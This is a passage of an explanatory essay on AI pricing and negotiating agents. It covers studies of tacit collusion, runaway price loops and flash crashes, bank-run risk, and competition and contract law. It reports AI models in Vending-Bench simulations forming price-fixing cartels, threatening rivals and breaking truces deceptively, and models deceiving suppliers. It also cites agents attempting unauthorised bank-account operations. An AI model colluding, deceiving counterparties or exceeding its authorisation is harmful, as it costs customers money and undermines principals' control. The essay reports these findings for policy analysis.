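The agents also wrote plans for the next round. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in those plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning about price wars. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted plans to undercut competitors, the price fell by about as much. This is good evidence that the plans influenced prices, although the effects were small and the researchers also erased the agent's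 other notes.

However, the agents rarely punished each other as severely as the theory assumes. With the first set of instructions, when a rival's price fell by $1, the agent's own price fell by only 10 cents the next round. With the second set, it fell by 2 cents. Lee tested markets with four sellers and likewise found that, once prices had settled, agents running Claude or Gemini lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

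This makes the high prices look fragile. In Lee's market, again with costs scaled to $10, a seller who dropped from the monopoly price of about $20.50 to $15 would earn about 70% more if the other three didn't change their prices. The cuts Lee observed were mostly small, so agents might respond more forcefully to a large one. But if they didn't, a seller could profit a lot by undercutting them.

The agents' starting prices might partly explain the high prices, but they can't be the whole explanation. In Lee's markets, every Gemini agent opened at $30 and every Claude agent at $25, both above the monopoly price, and they stopped cutting prices before they reached the competitive level. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) started its agents within five cents of the competitive price and still reports tacit collusion, even with a small open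 model.

The results with more sellers suggest that coordination is a bigger obstacle than patience. According to the formula, five sellers need a δ of just 0.8, which practically any business would meet. Yet Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and only 3% with five. Lee's four Claude agents, however, kept prices more than 40% above that level, so the number of sellers at which collusion breaks down depends on the AI model.

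Instructions about patience had mixed effects. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profits were always preferable to later ones, prices hardly changed. Keppo and colleagues found that two agents with very short horizons priced competitively, while pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one raised prices by 10%. These results are compatible because, under the formula, only extreme impatience should prevent collusion.

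None of these experiments varied the time between price changes. Prices in Lee's Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds, which would take up to 15 weeks if sellers repriced weekly and up to 15 seconds if they repriced every second. Faster repricing could therefore lead to high prices sooner without making them higher.

Bichler and colleagues came closest to testing slower pricing. Agents that chose a price every round, with a full record of their rivals' prices, could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, using summaries of their own profits, moved toward the competitive price. The slower agents also had different information and set a range of prices to draw from instead of a single price, so the effect of the delay can't be isolated. Still, the same kind of model can compete or keep prices high depending on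 how a firm sets it up. Calling a model for every price is expensive, so sellers of cheap goods may prefer the slower method.

### When rivals use the same agent

Rival shops that use the same model may find it easier to settle on a common price. If two Gemini agents both start at $30, they have in effect agreed on an opening price before trading begins, even though neither shop's owner has contacted the other.

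To see how much this matters, Lee filled four-seller markets with different combinations of cheap models from four companies. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. In the table, 0% means that sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100% means that they earned as much as a monopoly would. With prices again scaled to a cost of $10, the competitive price is $13.30.

| Models setting the four prices | Share of the monopoly gain | Average price |
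|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | $19.10 |
| Gemini only | 72% | $22.90 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | $15.10 |
| GPT only | −15% | $26.20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $20.80 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $15.60 |
| One of each | 2% | $14.10 |

The GPT agents did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Prices also rose too high in four of the 20 Gemini markets, where they stuck at $30 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A cartel setting prices to maximize its profit would have charged customers less in such markets.

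Using different models didn't reliably restore competition. Sellers in mixed markets captured 31% of the monopoly gain on average, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one model of each kind was much more competitive, but Gemini and Claude together kept prices higher than most people would expect from two companies' products. Most of the differences for particular mixtures were also too uncertain to rely on. Lee used each company's cheapest tier and set the models to reason as little as possible, so stronger agents may behave differently.

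The sellers that kept prices high often gained the least. When two Gemini agents competed with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged about $18.50 and captured 59% of the monopoly gain, while the DeepSeek agents charged $17.90 and captured 87%. A regulator that penalized the sellers who raised prices would therefore often penalize those who profited least.

A common provider could do more harm by pooling its clients' data. If one company handled negotiations for most furniture workshops in a city, it would know every private discount they offered. Its agents could respond to a rival's secret price cut as quickly as to a posted one, which would remove the main obstacle to collusion that Stigler identified. The provider would also have the motive that Hadfield and Koh describe, since agents that keep prices up are worth more to the workshops that buy them.

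### Agreements by email

Agents that can message each other can collude explicitly. Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds when they had a private channel. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, has seen similar agreements in much longer simulations. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other.

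Leaving business training out of Claude Opus 4.8 did not stop it from fixing prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors that earlier Claude models had shown, but the model still joined cartels, though less often. In one run, it considered whether someone might report it for collusion, agreed to collude anyway and raised prices for its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they didn't return to the agreed price.

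In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted its proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Earlier in one of those runs, Fable 5 had called price-fixing illegal and unethical. The models often recognized that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to break the law than they would be in a real shop.

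The agreements were not very stable. In a July experiment reported by TechCrunch and recounted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. With 90 bottles to sell and customers who always choose the cheapest, each of the three sellers would make a profit of $19.50 from an equal share at $2.15, while one seller would make $57.60 by selling all 90 at $2.14. In the same family of tests, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

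Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three later models deceived their suppliers but formed no cartels. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and finished with an average of $10,530, about $2,400 more than the runner-up. Fable 5, which had tried hardest to fix prices, came last in its own contest. These results show that a model can do well without colluding, but there were too few games to prove that colluding is a bad strategy.

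Because models changed within a few months, a result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. Four agents that each stop cutting prices at $20 leave no record comparable to an email agreeing to a $2.15 minimum.

### Shopping agents on the other side

Buyers' agents could make price cuts more rewarding. Suppose the two kettle shops each make $1,000 a week in profit at $50, and 100 shoppers tell their agents to buy as soon as the price reaches $45. A shop that drops to $45 could sell all 100 kettles within seconds and make $1,500 in profit. Even if this started a price war that cost the shop a week's profit, it would still gain $500.

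That works only if the shoppers' agents are faster than the other shop's. If the second shop matches the price before the orders go through, the two shops may split the customers and earn $750 each, less than they would lose in a week of price war. The marketplace could prevent this matching by collecting sealed offers and revealing them only when the round closes. The lower offer would then win every order before anyone could match it. But if the marketplace published the offers afterwards, the losing shop could still see the lower offer and retaliate in the next round.

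Pooling orders helps buyers for the same reason. A seller is much more tempted to cut its price to win 1,000 purchases at once than to win one. High-frequency negotiation could hurt buyers if it split their spending into many small deals, because each price cut would win very little before rivals responded.

For undercutting to lower prices, a shopping agent also has to choose the cheaper offer. The agents in Magentic Marketplace usually accepted the first proposal, which would have given sellers little reason to cut prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which sellers and a platform independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Customers lost money even though the sellers and the platform had no agreement. A competitor's lower price wouldn't help a customer whose agent was looking at the wrong offer.

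Buyers' agents may also learn not to bid against each other. Fish and colleagues tested auctions in which two agents valued the same item equally, so competition should have pushed bids up to its full value. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below that. For an item worth $100 to both, their profits would average $11.50 each, compared with 60 cents for agents told that higher bids win more often. The buyers' gain would come at the expense of the seller, such as someone auctioning a used bicycle.

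### What the law covers

Competition law deals fairly well with people who use software to carry out an agreement. In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined a company that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on posters sold through Amazon. Both used repricing software to keep to the agreement. Instructing an AI agent to collude is just as illegal.

Shared software is a harder case because each firm may deal only with the supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents to landlords using private data from their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using such data to recommend current rents and could train its models only on data at least a year old. This approach would apply well to a provider that pooled secret discounts from competing shops, but it would do little about independent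 agents that only watch each other's public prices.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone into adopting its recommended price. It also helps claimants get a case past the first stage. Shops that gave copies of one model access to each other's prices could well be using such an algorithm, but they would not break this law without an agreement or coercion.

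European law takes a similar position. In a 2016 case about the Lithuanian booking system Eturas, the EU's highest court ruled that travel agencies could be liable if they knew about a cap on discounts announced through the system and didn't distance themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. British guidance from the same year covers competitors that share sensitive information through a common algorithm. Neither makes it illegal for a firm to observe its rivals' prices and independently decide not to undercut them.

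American officials have also warned firms not to plead ignorance. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. That puts pressure on firms to understand their agents, but it doesn't tell them how. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a shop into collusion, the answer was no, even though agents running GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments. A shop owner could ask the right question, be reassured, and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

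Banning high prices that result from independent decisions would prohibit much ordinary business. A shop may keep its price at $50 because its costs are high, because customers like its service, or because it has noticed that price cuts never raise its profits. Regulators could instead test agents in simulated markets before firms use them. The tests would have to cover how each firm runs its agent and which agents its rivals use, because both changed the results for Bichler and Lee. For example, an agent that competes against copies of itself may stop competing when one rival switches to another supplier's agent.

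Rules on when prices can change don't require proof of what an agent intended. Since 2011, Austria has let petrol stations raise their prices only at noon but cut them at any time. A station can't test a higher price every few minutes to see whether others will follow, and one that cuts its price in the morning can't put it back up as soon as its rivals respond. Rivals can still match the cut immediately, however, so the rule leaves in place the quickest way to punish a station for cutting its price.

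## Whether fast negotiation could cause sudden crashes

Programs that watch each other's prices can keep them steadily too high, but they can also push a price to an absurd level that none of their owners wants. Such extreme prices come from a feedback loop, in which each agent's reaction makes the next one larger. Faster agents repeat the loop more times before anyone notices. The damage depends on what they are trading and what would make them stop.

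### A book for $23.7 million

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at more than $1.7 million, according to Eisen's account in *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*.

Both sellers set their prices by formula. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's, The Register (2011) reported. Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* summarises Eisen's guess that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order.

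Together, the two rules multiplied the price in every cycle by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A starting price of $100 would have grown to about $1,080 after ten cycles and $23.4 million after 52. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

Prices in a loop like this keep rising whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Because profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, almost any markup by bordeebook was enough to make them rise. With no markup, both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

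The climb from $100 takes 52 days at one cycle a day and less than a minute at one cycle a second. The fault is the same at either speed, but at the faster one nobody would have time to notice it. Even with daily cycles, a new copy cost over a million dollars for more than a week before either seller acted, since the formulas took ten more cycles to get from the prices that Eisen's colleague saw to the peak. A $200 ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb on about the third day.

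The episode did little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy. A similar loop would be worse if buyers had no alternative, or if their agents had orders to buy at any price.

Unlike a formula, a language model has some protection against absurd prices, because it should be able to recognize that no textbook is worth $23 million. But the GPT agents in Lee's experiment still set prices too high.

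### How the Flash Crash unfolded

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what is now called the Flash Crash. The CFTC and the SEC, which regulate American futures and share markets, published their findings that September.

The market was already weak because investors were worried about European government debt. By the afternoon, the main indices were more than 4% below their previous close, according to the official summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A mutual fund then began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a newspaper report that the fund was Waddell & Reed and the sale was worth $4.1 billion.

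The fund left the selling to a program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume every minute, regardless of price or time. A sale of that size would usually have taken five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

That afternoon, heavy trading didn't mean that there were plenty of buyers. It usually does, which is why tying sales to trading volume seems careful. High-frequency traders, who hold positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Every resale added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, according to the regulators, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

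To see how resales speed up such a program, suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in all. Total volume per minute then settles at

10,000 / (1 − 0.09*k*).

If nobody resells the contracts, *k* is 1, and the program sells about 990 a minute and finishes in 76 minutes. If *k* is 8, it sells about 3,200 a minute and finishes in 23 minutes. If *k* is 12, the denominator is negative, which means volume never settles and keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell, much as the price of the book kept growing.

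The indices fell another 5–6% within minutes. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, described in *Crash Cart* how traders who profit from price gaps between markets carried the fall elsewhere. CNN Money (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points and that about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared.

Futures prices began to recover after the exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, but there was a second crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their software to pause if prices looked wrong, so that someone could check them. Each pause was sensible, but when many firms paused at once, few real offers remained. Some orders were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to be used, so shares sold for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000.

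The Dow ended the day down only 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Chilton concluded there was no single culprit. The fund's order was a genuine hedge and made up 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading. It is better seen as the trigger than as the whole cause, since the same program might have finished unnoticed on a calmer day.

### What fast traders do when prices fall

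*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of individual trades to compare E-mini trading on 6 May with the three days before it. The most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, which counts against the idea that they deliberately drove the market down. It also means they didn't step in to hold it up, and because they never hold many contracts, they could not have absorbed 75,000.

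Fast traders often help in smaller emergencies. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that fast traders generally bought when slower traders were selling heavily, and sold when slower traders were buying. The study found little evidence that fast traders caused extreme price movements. They helped when a single share moved sharply, but when several did so at once, they took more offers from the market than they supplied.

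Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares and found nearly the opposite. On one of their measures, fast traders made the crashes significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. The researchers call the overall behaviour ambiguous. The results of the two studies may differ because they cover different lengths of time. A firm could easily add to a fall in the first second and buy during the next nine.

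The finding about several shares matters most for negotiation. A company that resells computing time can cover a shortage at one data centre by buying from others, but not if they are all short at the same moment, which is also when its customers most need computing time.

The quick recovery in 2010 is reassuring only for goods that can be held until prices recover. A shareholder who did nothing that afternoon lost very little. But a hotel can't sell last night's empty room after prices return to normal, and a factory that shut for an hour because electricity became too expensive has lost that hour's production.

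### One faulty server

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show that faulty software can harm a firm without any feedback between competitors. Knight was an American broker that sent customers' share orders to exchanges. Before 1 August, it changed the software that split large orders into smaller ones. A technician failed to copy the new code to one server and nobody checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server could no longer detect when a large order was complete, so it kept sending smaller ones.

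The SEC found that Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that the firm had ignored dozens of error messages before the trading began.

A household's agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it buys a $940 kitchen table, fails to record the purchase, and repeats this every second. After a minute, it has spent $56,400. A rule that a person must approve any purchase over $1,000 would never apply, because each table costs less. A $1,000 limit on the day's total spending would stop the agent from buying the second table.

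American regulators already required that kind of limit when Knight failed. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that under the market access rule, brokers must block duplicate orders and any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The rule was sound, but Knight's controls were not good enough to enforce it, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule.

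### From bicycles to bank deposits

A bad price for a used bicycle usually affects only the buyer and seller. If an agent pays $400 for one worth $65, its user loses $335, and nobody else has a reason to change a price. A runaway reaction requires goods that people treat as interchangeable, so that agents use the price of one to decide what to offer for the next.

Suppose computing time costs $1 an hour, there is a shortage, and every agent may pay up to 20% more than the previous hour's average price. As agents outbid each other, they reach that limit, which raises the average and therefore the next hour's limit. The price passes $10 after 13 hours, or after 13 minutes if the limit is based on the previous minute's average. An automatic spending limit prevents this loop only if it is a fixed sum that doesn't change with the market price.

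Agents that rebook at lower prices could suddenly cut a hotel's revenue. Suppose a hotel has sold 500 rooms at $200 with free cancellation, and lists its last ten at $150. An agent books one of the ten and cancels its user's $200 booking. The hotel's software puts the cancelled room back on sale at $150, and another agent books it. The discount was meant for ten rooms, but within minutes it could spread to all 500 bookings and cost the hotel $25,000. A few guests already rebook this way by hand. If agents did it for everyone, hotels would probably stop offering free cancellation.

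Crashes could be worse in electricity markets, because supply and demand must match at every moment. If a thousand agents all move their users' car charging to the cheapest minute, they create a new peak in demand.

Regulators worry most about runs on bank deposits. A bank lends out most of the money customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day without using AI agents. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up such runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

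This can happen without panic. Suppose a million customers each have $5,000 in a bank, and their agents are instructed to move the money whenever another bank pays 0.1 percentage points more. Each customer gains $5 a year. The first bank loses $5 billion in deposits in a morning, and if it has to sell bonds quickly at a 10% loss to pay them out, that costs it $500 million. Deposit insurance would not help, because these customers aren't leaving out of fear. That month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly said that autonomous systems could speed up movements of money even if each worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

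### Whether AI agents move together

A crash is more likely when most agents want to make the same trade at the same time, because few are left to take the other side. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Barr expects traders to act alike more often as they come to rely on AI models.

There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of every pair are equally correlated, *n* forecasters are worth

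*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a *ρ* of about 0.68. Adding more then achieves very little, since even a million would be worth fewer than 1.5. A market with a million users' agents could therefore contain hardly more independent judgement than a market with two.

Agents can make similar errors without copying each other, though. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors, in which optimism spread between agents and produced bubbles. TwinMarket's agents could influence each other's beliefs, which might explain the difference. Nobody has tested which behaviour would dominate in a real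 market.

Acting alike can be useful. The language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* improved prices by buying when a share was too cheap and selling when it was too expensive. But even if every agent judges the value correctly, they can still push the price past it by acting simultaneously.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $90. Each agent buys one share for every dollar the price is below $100, and sells one for every dollar it is above. Every share bought or sold moves the price by one cent.

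| Agents acting at once | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $90.00 | $95.00 | $97.50 | $98.75 |
| 100 | $90.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 250 | $90.00 | $115.00 | $77.50 | $133.75 |

With 250 agents, each round's correction is too large, and the price swings further from $100 every time. If the same 250 agents took turns and each saw the latest price before acting, the price would rise smoothly to about $99.19. The swings grow because the agents react before they can see the effects of one another's reactions. A price limit would also prevent this, because the price could not reach $115 if every agent refused to pay more than $100.

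Ordinary bargaining is safer than trading at whatever price the market offers, because a negotiating agent generally knows the worst price its user would accept. That protection disappears if the agent works out this limit from what others have recently paid.

Agents may also mislead each other on purpose. The survey describes a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social network. It learned to raise its profit by about 50% by manipulating another program that traded on public mood. An agent bargaining over computing time could likewise spread a false report of a shortage, which might lead every agent that reads the same sources to buy.

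### How close such a crash is

Central banks are warning about what more autonomous agents could do. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that AI agents still played only a limited part in the financial system's most important functions. In a survey published in October by the Bank of England and another British regulator, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control. Only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter reports.

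*Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey of research, calls crashes plausible if many agents share a model and try to sell at the same moment, but treats simulations as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Central banks are now running their own simulations. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described one called Logos in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. Logos puts AI portfolio managers in an artificial market to find out which features of their design cause herding.

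Large banks have already caught AI agents trying to carry out unauthorised operations in customers' accounts, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report of Barr's speech (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control agents, individually and in groups. Nothing like a bank run has resulted, and none of this is evidence that AI negotiators have caused a market crash. But few agents can act alone, so the lack of a crash so far is not much evidence of safety either.

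### Stopping agents in time

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best argument for trading halts. It was too short for a person to intervene, but it interrupted the selling and gave buyers' programs time to respond. Many stock exchanges now stop trading automatically when prices move too far. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities review these halts in light of AI trading.

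Halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell immediately. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. AI agents that knew about a halt could react even faster than those investors to trade before it took effect.

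Another difficulty is that bargaining agents often have no exchange between them, so if two million agents are negotiating privately with hotels, nobody can pause the whole market. A marketplace could stop deals on its own site, a card company could stop payments, and an AI company could stop every copy of its model. Stopping every copy would be risky because it could remove most of the buyers at once, as the trading firms' pauses did in 2010. Breeden wants researchers to explore a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

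Developers can build limits into each agent without a central authority. A fixed maximum price would have stopped the book's price at $200, and a daily spending limit would have capped Knight's losses. Many developers still leave these limits out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rated academic trading designs and found that none had implemented the controls it tested, which market rules already require.

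Human approval works best for unusual deals. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does. An approval threshold should apply to the agent's total spending as well as to single purchases, so that it catches an agent buying a second kitchen table. It could also apply to sudden price changes. A user might let an agent renew a $50 phone contract on its own but want to be asked if the price rises above $60.

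For bank deposits, a delay might be better than a maximum amount. If agents had to give a day's notice before moving money for a better interest rate, customers in the earlier example would lose about a cent and a half each, and the bank would have a day to raise its rate or find cash. But customers who feared that the bank was failing would hate to wait, and imposing a delay in the middle of a run would confirm their fears, so the notice period would have to be in place beforehand.

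### Who pays for a mistaken deal

Exchanges can also cancel trades after a crash. On 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had been moments earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them. But they cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the shares it had bought and sold, because cancellation rules protect the market from absurd prices. Knight had made far too many trades, but most were at fairly normal prices.

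Even justified cancellations of trades can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares for $1 each during a crash and resells them at $20. The price then returns to $40, and the exchange cancels the first trade but not the second. The trader gets $100 back but must spend $4,000 to replace the shares they sold for $2,000. A clear rule, published in advance, lets traders avoid that position. No exchange writes such rules for private deals between agents, so a cancelled sale could leave a chain of buyers arguing over who owns the item.

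Without an exchange, users have to rely on contract law, under which a bad bargain is normally binding. If a user lets an agent spend up to $100 and it pays $90 for a bicycle worth $65, the user has to honour the deal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

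The outcome is less clear if the agent pays $900. With a human representative, the user could usually refuse the deal if the seller knew about the $100 limit, but would usually be bound if the seller reasonably believed the representative had permission. A court might treat an AI agent the same way, particularly if the user had connected it to a payment card without setting a limit. But software is not legally a person, so the rules about representatives don't automatically apply to it. The American model law lets people undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, but it was written for errors such as typing 100 instead of 10, not for errors by the buyer's own agent.

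Many legal systems also let someone out of a contract if the other side knew about their mistake. Suppose a shop's agent accidentally offers a $900 bicycle for $9. A person who accepted knowing the price was wrong might lose the right to the bicycle. If a buyer's agent accepts instead, the court first has to decide whose knowledge counts.

After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court decided by a majority that the exchange had no right to do so, because the programmer had not known about or tried to exploit a mistake when writing the program. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules but fits a language model badly, since the model may detect the mistake during the negotiation, and even record that it has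 done so, while its user and developer are unaware of it.

Some consumers have a simpler protection. In the European Union and Britain, they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right covers a bicycle bought from a shop but not one bought from a private individual, and it excludes hotel bookings for particular dates. The United States has no such general right for online purchases.

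Breeden and the Financial Policy Committee list liability for agents' mistakes among the questions regulators still need to settle. If users always pay for these mistakes, developers have less reason to add spending limits. But users can let their agents buy recklessly and return whatever turns out badly if sellers always have to take the goods back. One reasonable compromise would make users responsible only up to a limit that their agent can prove to the seller before the deal. A seller that accepted $900 from an agent with a verified limit of $100 would then have no claim to the other $800.

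## Costs that fall on people outside the deal

Contract law settles which of two users bears the loss from a bad deal, but it offers little to people who took no part in the deal. Suppose a shop and a delivery firm agree on a 5 am delivery that suits them both, and the van wakes people living nearby. The lost sleep is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal, and neither side's agent has a reason to count it.

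Outsiders can also lose money through a transfer, which leaves society as a whole no worse off. If one buyer's agent offers $80 for a bicycle that another buyer was about to get for $65, the second buyer misses a bargain, but the seller receives $15 more. The neighbours' lost sleep, by contrast, is a real cost because nobody gains what they lose. Transfers and real costs can overlap, since a higher price moves money to the seller but may also stop someone from buying something they would have valued.

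Marketplaces record offers, prices and payments because they need them to complete a sale. They don't need to record effects on outsiders, such as neighbours' lost sleep. Experiments with AI negotiators have the same gap. Project Deal and the wholesale experiment by Liang and Xu, for example, covered only the two sides of each deal. A market could do well by that standard and still leave outsiders worse off.

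### Searches that somebody else pays for

Airlines have long handled fare searches that rarely lead to a sale, and the airline or its technology supplier pays for the computing each search uses. In *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*, Burke estimates that the industry handled 100 to 200 searches per ticket sold by 2005 and handles 10,000 to 20,000 in mid-2026. He expects AI agents to push the number to 200,000. Burke, an executive at a flight-data company that promotes its own remedy, acknowledges that these estimates are rough.

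AI agents aren't needed to explain most of the increase so far. PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad* starts with a person who makes 20 searches before buying. A price-comparison site can turn each search into 100 requests to airlines and travel agencies, which makes 2,000. Burke attributes another tenfold increase to features such as calendars that show a month of fares, which brings the total to 20,000.

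An agent can also keep searching long after a person would have given up. Skift reported that one company founder used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to collect 881,076 Etihad Airways fare options for a single trip (Smith, 2026, *Amadeus Has an Answer for AI's Infinite Search Problem*). One search can return many fares, so the agent ran fewer searches than that, but few people would have tried to collect that many fares by hand.

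Reliable cost figures are scarce. Skift describes a theoretical model in which searches by agents raise infrastructure costs to between $35 and $65 per booking, compared with a commission of $25 to $30. The travel technology company Travelport told PhocusWire that its hosting costs were "skyrocketing", but the report gives no amount. Steve Clagg, a consultant, writes in Business Travel News that almost nobody has published a comparison of the costs of human and AI searches.

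Suppose an agent runs 200,000 searches to save its user $20, and answering them costs the airlines $50, or a fortieth of a cent per search. The searches are worthwhile for the user, who pays none of the $50. The airlines have to recover it through fares, so passengers who searched only once help pay for it. The user's $20 saving is mostly a transfer from an airline, so it does little to offset the $50 of resources used in computing.

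Answering searches with less computing would help. Amadeus, which runs booking systems for airlines, can calculate answers to likely searches in advance instead of generating each one live. Burke's company proposes giving people rough price ranges until they are ready to book. If 99% of 200,000 searches got such a range, only 2,000 would need a full calculation, a tenth of today's upper estimate. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of the computing they require. IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025), a white paper from the airlines' trade association, proposes also counting the full offers and the computing effort behind each order.

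Stored answers suit list prices much better than negotiation. A fare range can serve thousands of travellers, but an offer a seller makes to one agent after five rounds of haggling is of little use to another agent. Clagg also warns that travellers may get the answer that was cheapest to provide and never know a better one existed.

### Charging for messages

Stock exchanges have a similar problem with orders that traders place and then cancel. Cancellations rose from 5% of orders in 1990 to more than 94% in 2018, according to *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior*. The SEC's *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement* reported about 22 cancellations for every trade in late 2013. The ratio was below 10 for orders at or inside the best available prices and 117 for orders more than half a percent away from them.

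Some of these cancellations are useful because they protect market makers from sniping. A good fee would therefore discourage useless messages without penalising traders who keep their prices up to date.

In September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging 0.05 Norwegian kroner, a little under one US cent at the time, for each message beyond 70 per completed order in a month (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018). Orders that stayed in place for more than a second didn't count, and neither did changes that improved the price or the quantity on offer. *Throttling hyperactive robots*, their study of the fee, reports that the traders with the most messages per trade cut back, and it found no harm to spreads or other measures of market quality.

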